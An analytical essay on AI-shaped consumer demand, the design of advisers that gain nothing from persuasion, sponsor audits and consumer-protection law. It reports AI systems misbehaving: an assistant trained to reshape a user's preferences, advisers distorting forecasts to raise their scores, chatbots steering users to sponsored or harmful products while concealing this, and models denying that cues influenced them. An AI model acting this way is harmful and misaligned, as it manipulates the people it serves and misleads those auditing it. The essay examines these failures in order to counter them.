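To isolate the effect of shaped demand, suppose that people keep their incomes and spend 100 altogether. Each unit of spending they would have chosen anyway gives them 1.5 units of benefit. Each unit of induced spending, which happens only because a seller persuaded them, gives them 0.6. The persuasion itself uses up resources worth 5 units of benefit. If s is the induced share of spending, the total benefit is

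B = 100 × [1.5(1 − s) + 0.6s] − 5

Without persuasion, 100 units of spending yield a benefit of 150. If 40 percent of that spending is induced, the other 60 units yield 90 and the induced 40 yield 24, which leaves 109 after subtracting the cost of persuasion. People have lost more than a quarter of the benefit, even though a person requested every unit and the rule has not been broken. Total spending is 100 in both cases, so an economist looking only at sales would find no difference.

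These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much good the induced purchases do. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Share of spending induced | Induced unit yields 0.6 | Induced unit yields 1.2 | Induced unit yields 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no persuasion | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 10% | 136 | 142 | 148 |
| 40% | 109 | 133 | 157 |
| 60% | 91 | 127 | 163 |

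The last column describes persuasion that leads people to things they like better than what they would have bought, as when someone learns to love Austen. Even this persuasion has to change enough purchases to cover its own cost. In the 0.6 column, once more than half of people's spending is induced, they get less benefit than the 100 they spent, though still more than zero. If 40 percent of spending were induced, each induced unit would have to do about 2.1 units of harm for the total benefit to fall to zero. Opioids and infant formula mixed with dirty water may have been that harmful to some buyers, but most products that people buy on impulse aren't.

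Some of these numbers could be estimated from evidence. Company accounts roughly show what persuasion costs, though some of that money pays for useful information and free entertainment. Experiments that withhold advertising from some people could estimate the induced share of demand. They would need to track people's whole budgets, because a runner who doesn't buy boots will spend the money on something else. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of unwanted social media use is a similar measure, but it covers only one activity, and persuasion doesn't cause all of that use.

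The benefit of each purchase is much harder to measure. Researchers can ask buyers months later whether they would buy again, or measure health and savings directly. They would still have to choose between people's earlier and later tastes, as Dixit and Norman did. No study has produced a figure like 0.6 for a whole economy.

### What holds the loop back

Competition doesn't necessarily keep the induced share small. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that markets reliably exploit people's weaknesses. They use "phishing" for any way of getting people to do what benefits the phisher but not them. In a 2015 interview with the IMF, Akerlof explained that in equilibrium someone will take any profit that is left, and human error offers plenty of chances for profit. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Akerlof and Shiller think companies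 phish less from malice than because those that refuse will lose out to those that don't.

Akerlof and Shiller aren't hostile to markets. Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015) quotes them as saying that free markets produce things that are good for both sides as well as "good-for-me/bad-for-you's". Their argument explains why sellers will try to induce sales, but not how many they will induce.

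The runner has limited money and time, so he must eventually give up one purchase to make another. This limits his total spending but not the share of it that sellers induce, and he can raise the total by borrowing or working longer hours.

Rival persuaders often cancel one another out. If a boot maker and a roller maker both try to persuade the runner, he may buy what he would have bought anyway. A commenter on Davidson's essay gives a hopeful version of this argument, saying that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked them, because hardly any of their defenders were as witty. The commenter suggests that with AI, a group with only 1 percent of the resources might make material nearly as engaging as everyone else's, so people would be free to choose the side they preferred.

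Messages that cancel each other out still cost money. Suppose sellers earn a profit of 25 percent on the 40 induced units in the model, or 10 in total. Rivals competing for those sales may spend nearly all of that profit on persuasion. The cost of persuasion then rises from 5 to almost 10, and the total benefit falls to about 104, with no additional induced purchases.

Buyers also learn from bad purchases. Someone who finds the boots useless won't buy another pair and may warn her running club. This learning works well for products that people buy often and can judge for themselves, but poorly for credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. People may also not copy those who flourish, as Davidson hopes they will, because abstaining can look like failure. The students who stayed on TikTok expected to be worse off if they were the only ones to quit.

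People may not be much better protected by knowing that someone is trying to persuade them either. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The AI did much worse when the researchers stopped it from using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This is reassuring if the truth is easier to support with facts than falsehoods are. But the book experiment showed that a seller can mislead people by choosing which true things to emphasise. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations don't give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods, so they may keep needing the AI's help.

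Defensive AI tools could provide that help. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes a market in which people state their goals and limits, and their own agents then question and negotiate with sellers' agents. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman expected that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo most of the manipulation by systems that maximise clicks.

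Such tools are better at exposing a false claim than at changing a custom. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that harmful competition can continue even if everyone has a perfectly loyal AI. The runner's agent can tell him the boots do little, but he may still want a pair if his whole club wears them. Agents might do more by helping people act together, such as by arranging for all the students at a university to leave TikTok at once.

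People need food, sleep and warmth whatever sellers do. If these needs take up 30 of the 100 units of spending, sellers can induce at most 70 percent of it, which leaves a benefit of 82. The protected share shrinks as people get richer. If spending rises to 1,000 and needs still cost 30, they make up only 3 percent of it. This supports Galbraith's point that wants become easier to manufacture in a rich society.

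But the same calculation also counts against the bleakest predictions. If all the other 970 units were induced and persuasion cost 50, people would still get a benefit of 577, nearly four times what they got from spending 100 with no persuasion. That figure is too high, because it assumes that an additional unit does a rich person as much good as a poor one, but an economy can still waste most of its potential and leave people better off than before.

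### What could weaken these limits

Cheaper personal persuasion lets sellers profitably approach more people. Suppose a conversation with a human salesperson costs $7.50, and each additional pair of boots sold earns the maker $60. The conversations pay for themselves only if at least one in eight leads to an additional sale. If an AI conversation costs 5 cents, one in 1,200 is enough. AI can also be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they compared it with professional canvassers. Buyers' incomes and time don't grow to match, so many of these attempts will compete for the same money, but sellers will be able to pursue customers and promote products that were never worth a salesperson's time.

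Rivalry between companies would protect people less if one company owned both the adviser and the seller. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. If the company behind the runner's assistant also owns his video feed and takes a commission on everything he buys, fewer rivals can reach him. The company also gains from almost any new want, because it earns a commission on every brand. This gives it an incentive like De Beers's for thousands of products, even if each of its services is as bounded as Drexler would like.

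Buyers could switch to an independent adviser, but Davidson describes how they might not want to. In the strongest case he can make for gradual disempowerment, people prefer AI that flatters them, so the market rewards it, and developers slowly stop offering AI that tells hard truths. Sellers can therefore shape the demand for independent advice too. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that it would go very far, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

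Persuasion can also target votes and rules, and rules maintain several of the other limits, such as the right to return a product or use an independent agent. Kulveit and colleagues stress that power in one system can be used to gain power in another, and give the tobacco industry as an example. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) summarises economist George Stigler's 1971 explanation of why regulators often end up serving the industries they oversee. If a rule change is worth $100 million to each of three companies and costs 300 million people $1 each, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will object.

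*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. This is a substantial safeguard, and AI could strengthen it by helping ordinary people follow dull rule changes. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot also moved political views very little. But lobbying can succeed without changing public opinion, so the rules may still be bad even if voters are hard to persuade.

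### Which claims follow?

The weakest claim is that an economy can answer only human requests and still serve people worse than it could. In the model, this happens whenever induced purchases do less good than the ones they replace. It has happened in at least one large market, the one for OxyContin. It is still unclear whether persuasion as a whole has this effect, because some advertising informs people or introduces them to things they come to love.

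The problem won't necessarily keep growing. AI makes persuasion cheaper, but it also makes advice and comparison cheaper, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. The answer probably depends on who owns the advisers. The induced share of demand could fall below today's level if there are many independent advisers, or rise far above it if a few companies both advise and sell.

An economy that answers only human requests could still stop serving people altogether, because requiring requests to come from humans doesn't ensure that answering them does any good. But shaped demand would cause this only if the purchases it induced did serious harm on average, and if learning, competition, defensive tools and politics all failed to stop them for a long time. The evidence on advertising and AI persuasion comes nowhere near showing that. The economy is more likely to stop serving most people because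 they lose their income, and with it the ability to make requests that anyone answers, while it continues to serve its owners.

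## Can an AI adviser be built that gains nothing from persuading?

A client could trust an AI adviser more if the adviser had nothing to gain from persuading them. Drexler argues in Section 25 of his report that developers can build such an adviser by changing how they score its advice.

Suppose a developer scores each recommendation by how much good it does. Advice that clients ignore does no good, so the adviser can raise its score by finding a better plan or by getting more clients to accept the plan it has. Drexler expects a very capable adviser trained this way to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. This could happen even if nobody pays the adviser a commission and the score measures the client's real benefit.

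Drexler would score the results on the condition that the client accepts the advice:

score on results = P(accept) × V

score on results given acceptance = V

Here V is the value of the plan to someone who follows it. Suppose the runner with sore calves could follow plan A, twelve weeks of hard exercises, or plan B, gentle stretching. Plan A is worth 10, and 30 percent of runners would accept it. Plan B is worth 7, and 90 percent would accept it. Refusing both is worth 0.

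| Advice | Would accept | Score on results | Score on results given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, plainly worded | 30% | 3 | 10 |
| Plan B, plainly worded | 90% | 6.3 | 7 |
| Plan A, persuasively worded | 80% | 8 | 10 |

An adviser scored on results will recommend B if it can use only plain wording, but if it can use persuasive wording, it will use it to promote A. An adviser scored on the results if its advice is accepted will recommend A and gain nothing from persuasive wording. As Drexler explains, the expected value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on how likely the action is.

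However, an adviser that ignores whether people will follow its advice can help them less. If 100 runners hear only about plan A, 30 follow it and gain 300 between them, whereas plan B would have given them 630. A good physiotherapist considers what patients will do. Drexler suggests offering several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. If the 30 runners who would accept A choose it from the list, and 60 of the others choose B, the total rises to 720. The adviser could still steer people by leaving an option off the list, so the developer would also need to check what it omits.

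### Where the argument weakens

Drexler's argument assumes that wording changes how many people accept the advice but not which people. Suppose half of all runners would gain 16 from plan A and the other half would gain 4. If 30 percent of each group accept, the average gain among those who accept is 10. Now suppose a new description of the plan attracts 50 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Overall acceptance is still 30 percent, but the average gain, and with it the adviser's score, rises to 14. The plan is the same, and a fifth of the runners in the second group have lost a gain of 4.

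A lottery can keep an adviser from gaining by persuasion, because chance then decides who tries each plan. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a rule that divides the adviser's score by the probability of choosing the action. If the score for plan A is 10 before this adjustment and a runner has a 20 percent chance of getting the plan, the adviser receives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 when the runner gets it and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10. The average would be the same at any other probability above zero. But every option must have some chance of selection, even those that look bad, which may be acceptable for recommending songs but hardly for choosing surgery.

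Training the adviser to forecast accurately is also difficult. A developer would normally score its forecasts for accuracy, but *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that a client takes only one action, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the other actions were right.

Suppose rest has a 50 percent chance of curing the runner's calves and recovery boots have a 10 percent chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports both chances honestly, the runner rests and its average score is −0.69. If it says that rest has only a 5 percent chance of working, he tries the boots, and its honest forecast for the boots scores −0.33 on average. The adviser scores higher by talking him out of the better treatment, because the outcome of using the boots is easier to predict.

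*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can avoid this problem if the client always picks the action that looks best. It proposes using competing advisers with zero-sum scores, so that one gains only what another loses. The client acts on the most favourable forecast any adviser gives. If a rival honestly gives rest a 50 percent chance, the runner rests, and the dishonest adviser averages −1.52 against the rival's −0.69. An adviser that exaggerated the boots' chances would also lose, because the runner would try them. The developer has to run at least two advisers and keep them from colluding.

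Other remedies have narrower uses. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scores for an expert who has a stake in the client's decision, but setting them properly requires some idea of the stake's size. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommendation against an outside outcome, whether or not the client follows it. This would work for advice about carrying an umbrella, since the client can see whether it rained either way, but not for advice about a treatment the client never tried, since its effect can't be observed.

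The most serious weakness is that advice can change the tastes people use to judge its results. In their paper on changeable preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about health instead, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied.

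Scoring only the advice that Alice accepts wouldn't prevent this. In the runner's case, suppose flattery leads people who follow plan B to rate it 12 instead of 7. The adviser will then recommend B and flatter them, even though it gains nothing from their acceptance. A developer can reduce this risk by measuring an outcome such as pain-free running after three months, which is harder to inflate with flattery than satisfaction is. For many purchases, though, satisfaction is much of what people are paying for.

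### Giving no credit for changed tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward for changing people's tastes. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like. Training gives the system no credit for results it gets by changing those beliefs, so the developer doesn't have to decide which beliefs are good.

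To do this, the developer picks a default action, such as recommending something at random, and estimates how the user's tastes would develop under it. The developer then scores every other action as if the user's tastes had developed in that way:

ordinary score = U(a, Z_a)

score without credit for influence = U(a, Z_default)

Here U is the total reward, a is the action, and Z is the user's tastes as they would be after either the action or the default.

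In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Under the new objective, the developer scores the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. A recommender trained like this could likewise respond to a new taste without any incentive to create one.

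In the runner's video app, ten gear clips got 6.2 clicks on average, against 5 for ten technique clips, because seeing gear clips made him keener on gear. If the developer scores the clips as if the runner's tastes had never changed, the gear clips count for only 2 clicks, and the app learns to show him technique.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the system's influence is mostly harmless when it has no incentive to exert any. This would not be so if, for example, the articles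 a reader finds most interesting also happen to radicalise him.

The objective is also hard to calculate. Experiments alone can't identify the necessary effects beyond a single step, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues left out readers' loyalty to the service, arguing that a good service may fairly earn it. But some students used TikTok while wishing it didn't exist, which suggests that loyalty may need protection too.

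### Penalties, short horizons and considered preferences

A developer can also make influence costly. In their work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues train a system to maximise

E_now + ν₁ · E_initial + ν₂ · E_random

where the three terms judge the items a user chooses by the user's current tastes, initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count.

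For recommenders that plan many steps ahead, the penalty raised the sum of the three measures from 6.33 to 16.05 in simulation, but reduced engagement by 30 percent. When the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past records, which is all a real company would have, the penalty also raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52, and reduced engagement by 14 percent.

The penalty applies to any change the developer hasn't marked as safe, so it would also discourage an app from getting a bored reader to love poetry.

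A simpler approach is to limit how far ahead the system plans, and Carroll and colleagues' later paper separates the effects of doing so. A system that looks only a few steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes longer, and it has less reason to start one whose rewards come slowly. But it also misses delayed harm, as with clickbait, and the limit offers little protection against an adviser that can persuade someone within a single conversation.

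Another option is to rank advice by what people would want on reflection. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' own ratings, they reduced political hostility, though mostly by removing posts from the other side. Ratings take time to give, and a persuasive adviser may influence them too. Someone must also decide which judgement counts as considered. Alice's original request looks like her considered judgement, but an assistant that always held her to it would not let her change her mind.

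### Comparing answers with and without a sponsor

An auditor can test an assistant by giving it the same requests with and without a sponsor and comparing the answers, which doesn't require settling whose tastes count. Qiu and Mei point out that an assistant may favour a product because someone paid the company that runs it, because the product is the company's own, or because an outsider manipulated the model. These causes can produce much the same answers, so an auditor who switches off only the paid sponsorship will miss the other two.

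An auditor would be unwise to rely on a model's own account of what influenced it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested cues that favoured one answer to a moral question. Sometimes a model's choices shifted significantly the other way, and in 78 percent of these cases the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. The results may be different for shopping advice.

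*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested that the model favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each user could take a sponsored flight or another at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

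The cheaper flight is a rough baseline because an honest adviser would have little reason to recommend paying twice as much. Questions about recovery boots rarely have such an obvious right answer, so an auditor would need to see what the assistant recommends without the sponsor. If it recommends a brand 20 percent of the time without a sponsor and 22 percent with one, the auditor would need about 6,500 answers of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Collecting them would cost less than measuring sales. But outsiders can't switch off the sponsor's instructions in a company's product, so they need the company's help.

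Audits can also go badly wrong for technical reasons. When *Just Ask for a Table* tried to reproduce Wu and colleagues' results, a model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65. In another test, the grader saw the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and counted this as telling the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3 percent instead of about 96. A regulator relying on either figure would have cleared the assistants.

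After fixing these faults, the researchers found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent in the original study. They think OpenAI probably changed the model in the meantime, so an audit may need repeating after every update.

Some failures can be identified without a baseline. When told to promote payday lenders, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress. Asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated the sponsored flight recommendations, but a table of payday lenders would do little to help someone who shouldn't borrow from any of them.

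### What competition rewards

Drexler acknowledges in Section 25.7 that competition may defeat his proposal. He writes that if developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, the incentives are "perverse", because the most appealing advice will often be harmful.

Suppose a company trains ten versions of an adviser and scores each one only on the results of runners who accept its advice. All ten recommend plan A, and none has gained anything from persuasive wording. But their wording differs slightly by chance, so the share of runners who accept the plan ranges from 25 to 40 percent, depending on the version. If the company keeps the version that the most people follow, makes ten variations of it and repeats the process every month, the adviser will become steadily more persuasive. Krueger and colleagues studied this outer loop. To prevent this effect, the company would have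 to ignore acceptance when choosing which version to release, as well as in training.

A company may be unwilling to build such an adviser if a rival's more seductive one is taking its customers. A 30 percent loss of engagement, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, would be a lot for a company that depends on advertising. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that careful training may not be enough, because a mild suggestion from the business that deploys the model can often make it favour a sponsor.

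Competition can favour an honest adviser when clients can check the results, but it favours the more appealing adviser for credence goods, such as the tenant's contract review, whose quality clients can't judge even afterwards.

Drexler expected people to use AI to deceive others on a vast scale, for profit and power. He thought effective countermeasures would probably also require AI systems whose communication influences large audiences. Their developers would have to decide whether to score them on how many people they persuade.

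## Which laws limit the shaping of demand, and do they reach AI services?

A law that binds every company could stop honest AI advisers from losing customers to more seductive rivals. Many laws already limit how sellers influence buyers, but legislators wrote most of them for advertisements, websites or licensed professionals, and an AI service can fall outside all of these categories.

### Disclosing advertising

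American and European law require companies to make clear when content is advertising. A regulator has to show that someone paid for the content and that people couldn't easily tell, but not that the advertisement changed what anyone wanted. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against LendEDU, a loan-comparison website that had called its rankings objective while selling places in them. An AI assistant that sold places in its rankings of recovery boots while calling them objective would face similar legal trouble.

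If a sponsor instead pays the assistant to talk more about recovery equipment in general, there may be no advertisement to label. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August, is meant to cover such payments. Services with more than 50,000 monthly users would have to disclose paid mentions, rankings and omissions, even in general advice. They would also have to say when an answer drew on instructions, documents or training data that a sponsor had supplied or funded. Each company would keep a register of its commercial arrangements, and an injured user could sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or for actual losses if higher.

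The bill applies only where money, data or some other benefit changes hands, so it does not cover a company that favours its own products. Qiu and Mei suggest antitrust enforcement for such favouritism, and better security against outsiders who manipulate the model.

Disclosure may also do little to help the person who reads it, as the labels in the book experiment suggest. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Their suggestions averaged about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

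Disclosure may influence companies more than users. Sellers in Erlei's experiment mostly stopped choosing a selfish AI once buyers could see its goal. Magaziner's register could also help a regulator decide which AI answers to compare with and without a sponsor.

### Banning deception and manipulation

The FTC can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against unfair practices, but only if it shows a substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that wider benefits don't outweigh.

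In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC relied partly on a law that requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms, get informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel. An AI agent that signed its user up for a subscription would raise the same questions. But the FTC would have had a much weaker case if Amazon had only made people want Prime, because a customer who understands the terms and chooses to subscribe has consented.

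The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* notes that both bans may affect the design of AI agents. To prove manipulation, a regulator must show that

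- the system used one of the forbidden techniques,
- this appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision,
- they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

An assistant that manipulated the runner into buying $280 boots might meet every condition except the last. The article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of a million runners. It would still have to prove what the runners would have done otherwise. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

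Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. But it excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers, and the Act may not apply to AI agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, two Italian authorities disagree on whether it does, and the European Commission is still considering the question.

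### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would fill some of these gaps. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to any company that sells to consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal's ban on manipulative design would cover every trader with an online interface. A regulator would need to show only that the design was likely to deceive or manipulate people or distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

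Regulators would need even less evidence against blacklisted practices. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 of them, ten of which are "dark patterns", or manipulative interface designs. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, which might cover a companion chatbot that keeps answering a goodbye with reasons to stay. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore act against a service that sells attention even if the user never bought anything.

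The rules on addictive design are weaker. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. An off switch would probably help less than the limits in Allcott's experiment did, because a company that profits from longer visits has little reason to show people how to use the switch.

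The proposal also leaves out a general ban, favoured in the Commission's impact assessment, on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It forbids advertisers to target people using sensitive data, such as health records, or to profile anyone they know to be a child. An advertiser who reached a lonely adult when she felt worst might break neither rule. Her loneliness could still count under the general rules, but only if it was serious enough to impair her judgement. DSA Observatory (2026) had proposed a broader rule, under which exploiting digital vulnerability would itself breach a trader's professional duties.

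None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments must first agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which the rules would be fully binding by 2030. Companies still have time to weaken them. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms.

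### Separating advice from sale

Medicine and finance have stricter rules, which forbid some conflicts of interest outright. In the United States, the Stark Law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, such as scans, to a business in which the doctor or a close relative has a financial interest. The government doesn't have to prove that the service was unnecessary or that the doctor meant to profit. Since 2013, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary savers, and a regulator only has to show that the payment was made.

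These rules suit credence goods well because nobody has to judge whether the advice was bad. There is also some evidence that they work. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that American sales of variable annuities, a retirement product, were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule requiring brokers to put retirement savers' interests first, and sales of high-cost annuities fell by 52 percent. A federal appeals court struck down the rule two years later.

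Taiwan's experience shows how a company can get round such a rule. In 1997, the government began to bar doctors from selling the medicines they prescribed. Chou and colleagues (2003) found that clinics without their own pharmacist became 17 to 34 percent less likely to prescribe. But clinics could keep dispensing if they hired a pharmacist, and total health spending didn't fall. An AI company that profits from both its answering model and a separately run advertising system is in much the same position as a doctor who employs the pharmacist.

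Britain's ban meant that savers had to pay for advice directly, and those with little money often went without. A government review found that the share of investment products people bought without advice rose from about 40 percent to two-thirds within a few years, though the ban was probably not the only cause.

Most AI services fall outside these rules, which apply only to particular professions or payments. The Stark Law covers doctors, so a chatbot that suggests a scan and carries the clinic's advertisement doesn't break it. A separate American anti-kickback law covers anyone who takes money to recommend care, but only when a federal health programme pays for the care, and prosecutors must prove intent. The tenant's AI legal service can generally recommend its own $80 contract review without breaking any rule of this kind.

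### Protecting children and restricting products

Some laws ban even honest advertising to certain audiences or for certain products. Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis compared families there with similar families elsewhere and estimated that the ban made affected households 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week. The ban had less effect on English-speaking families, whose children could watch advertisements on stations from outside the province. A national rule for chatbots could have the same weakness if children can easily use foreign chatbots.

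American legislators have so far concentrated on children and companion apps. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by late August and listed 16 enacted state laws. Most of these laws require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and several require a reminder every three hours. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but Kirk's participants knew they were talking to an AI and still came to want more of its company. Some bills go further and prohibit chatbots from urging users to stay or discouraging them from taking breaks.

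Rules on advertising in chatbots are less common. Utah requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and restricts marketing that uses what people tell them. A federal bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, had passed a Senate committee by August. According to the office of Sen. Edward Markey, it would ban chatbot advertisements to minors and features, such as push alerts, that encourage minors to use chatbots.

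Limits on advertising particular products are easier to enforce than limits on manipulation, because a regulator can recognise a cigarette advertisement without studying its effects. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends banning chatbot advertisements for harmful products. Without such a ban, someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day might see an advertisement for alcohol delivery. But the assistant could also suggest a drink in its own answer, and an advertising ban wouldn't apply if nobody had paid for the suggestion.

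### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a broader rule. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users a more limited duty of this kind, because users depend on the companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't check how they use the information. The companies could still earn money from advertising, but they couldn't use what they learned to betray or manipulate users.

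Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised this idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They compared a company that depends on advertising to a doctor who earns most of his income by helping other businesses market things to his patients. Such a company has a conflict of interest, and its directors also owe duties to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty of loyalty would leave the business model unchanged and distract from stronger remedies, such as reducing the companies' market power. Balkin replied that companies must already obey the law even when it costs their shareholders money. This answers the point about shareholders but leaves open how much advertising a loyal service may carry.

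An assistant that advertisers pay for is a good test. The table shows how two versions of the duty would probably apply to it.

| What the company does | Duty not to betray users | Duty not to profit from users' trust without their informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a labelled boot advertisement below an unaffected answer | Allowed | Allowed if users have agreed |
| Secretly takes money to recommend the boots in its answer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
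| Secretly takes money to dwell on recovery equipment | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Forbidden, but hard to detect |
| Releases whichever version of its model brings in the most advertising money | Unclear | Forbidden unless users have agreed |

The last row matters most if Khan and Pozen are right about incentives. The weaker duty might let the company keep making its assistant better at producing conversations that advertisers like. The stricter duty would forbid this, but the company could try to satisfy it by having users click "I agree" to terms they haven't read.

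Current work concentrates on shopping agents, whose loyalty is easier to define. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, is working with Stanford researchers on what it calls loyal agents. Tamim's *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025) describes how the law professor Christoph Busch urged the EU to adapt consumer law to purchases that machines make. The Commission has now proposed rules for such purchases. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that people would choose whether their agent must confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a purchase, or any conflict of interest with the seller, and ask for approval.

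If the runner allows any purchase under $300 without his approval, an agent he pays for by subscription could order the boots at once. One that earns a commission on them would have to tell him so and wait for his approval, which gives companies a reason to avoid commissions. The right treatment is less clear if the boot maker pays nothing for the sale but advertises elsewhere in the same assistant. Treating that advertising as a conflict of interest would make an assistant with tens of thousands of advertisers interrupt its users constantly, and they might learn to approve everything. But exempting it would leave the assistant's main source of income outside the rule.

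On either reading, the agent discloses the conflict only when it proposes a purchase. By then, the runner's video feed may already have persuaded him that he needs the boots. The rule also excludes financial services, where bad advice can be especially expensive.

### The case against regulation

American courts give truthful advertising considerable protection as speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict it only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing. It held that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". This protection can allow serious harm, since Purdue had used such targeting to sell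 OxyContin.

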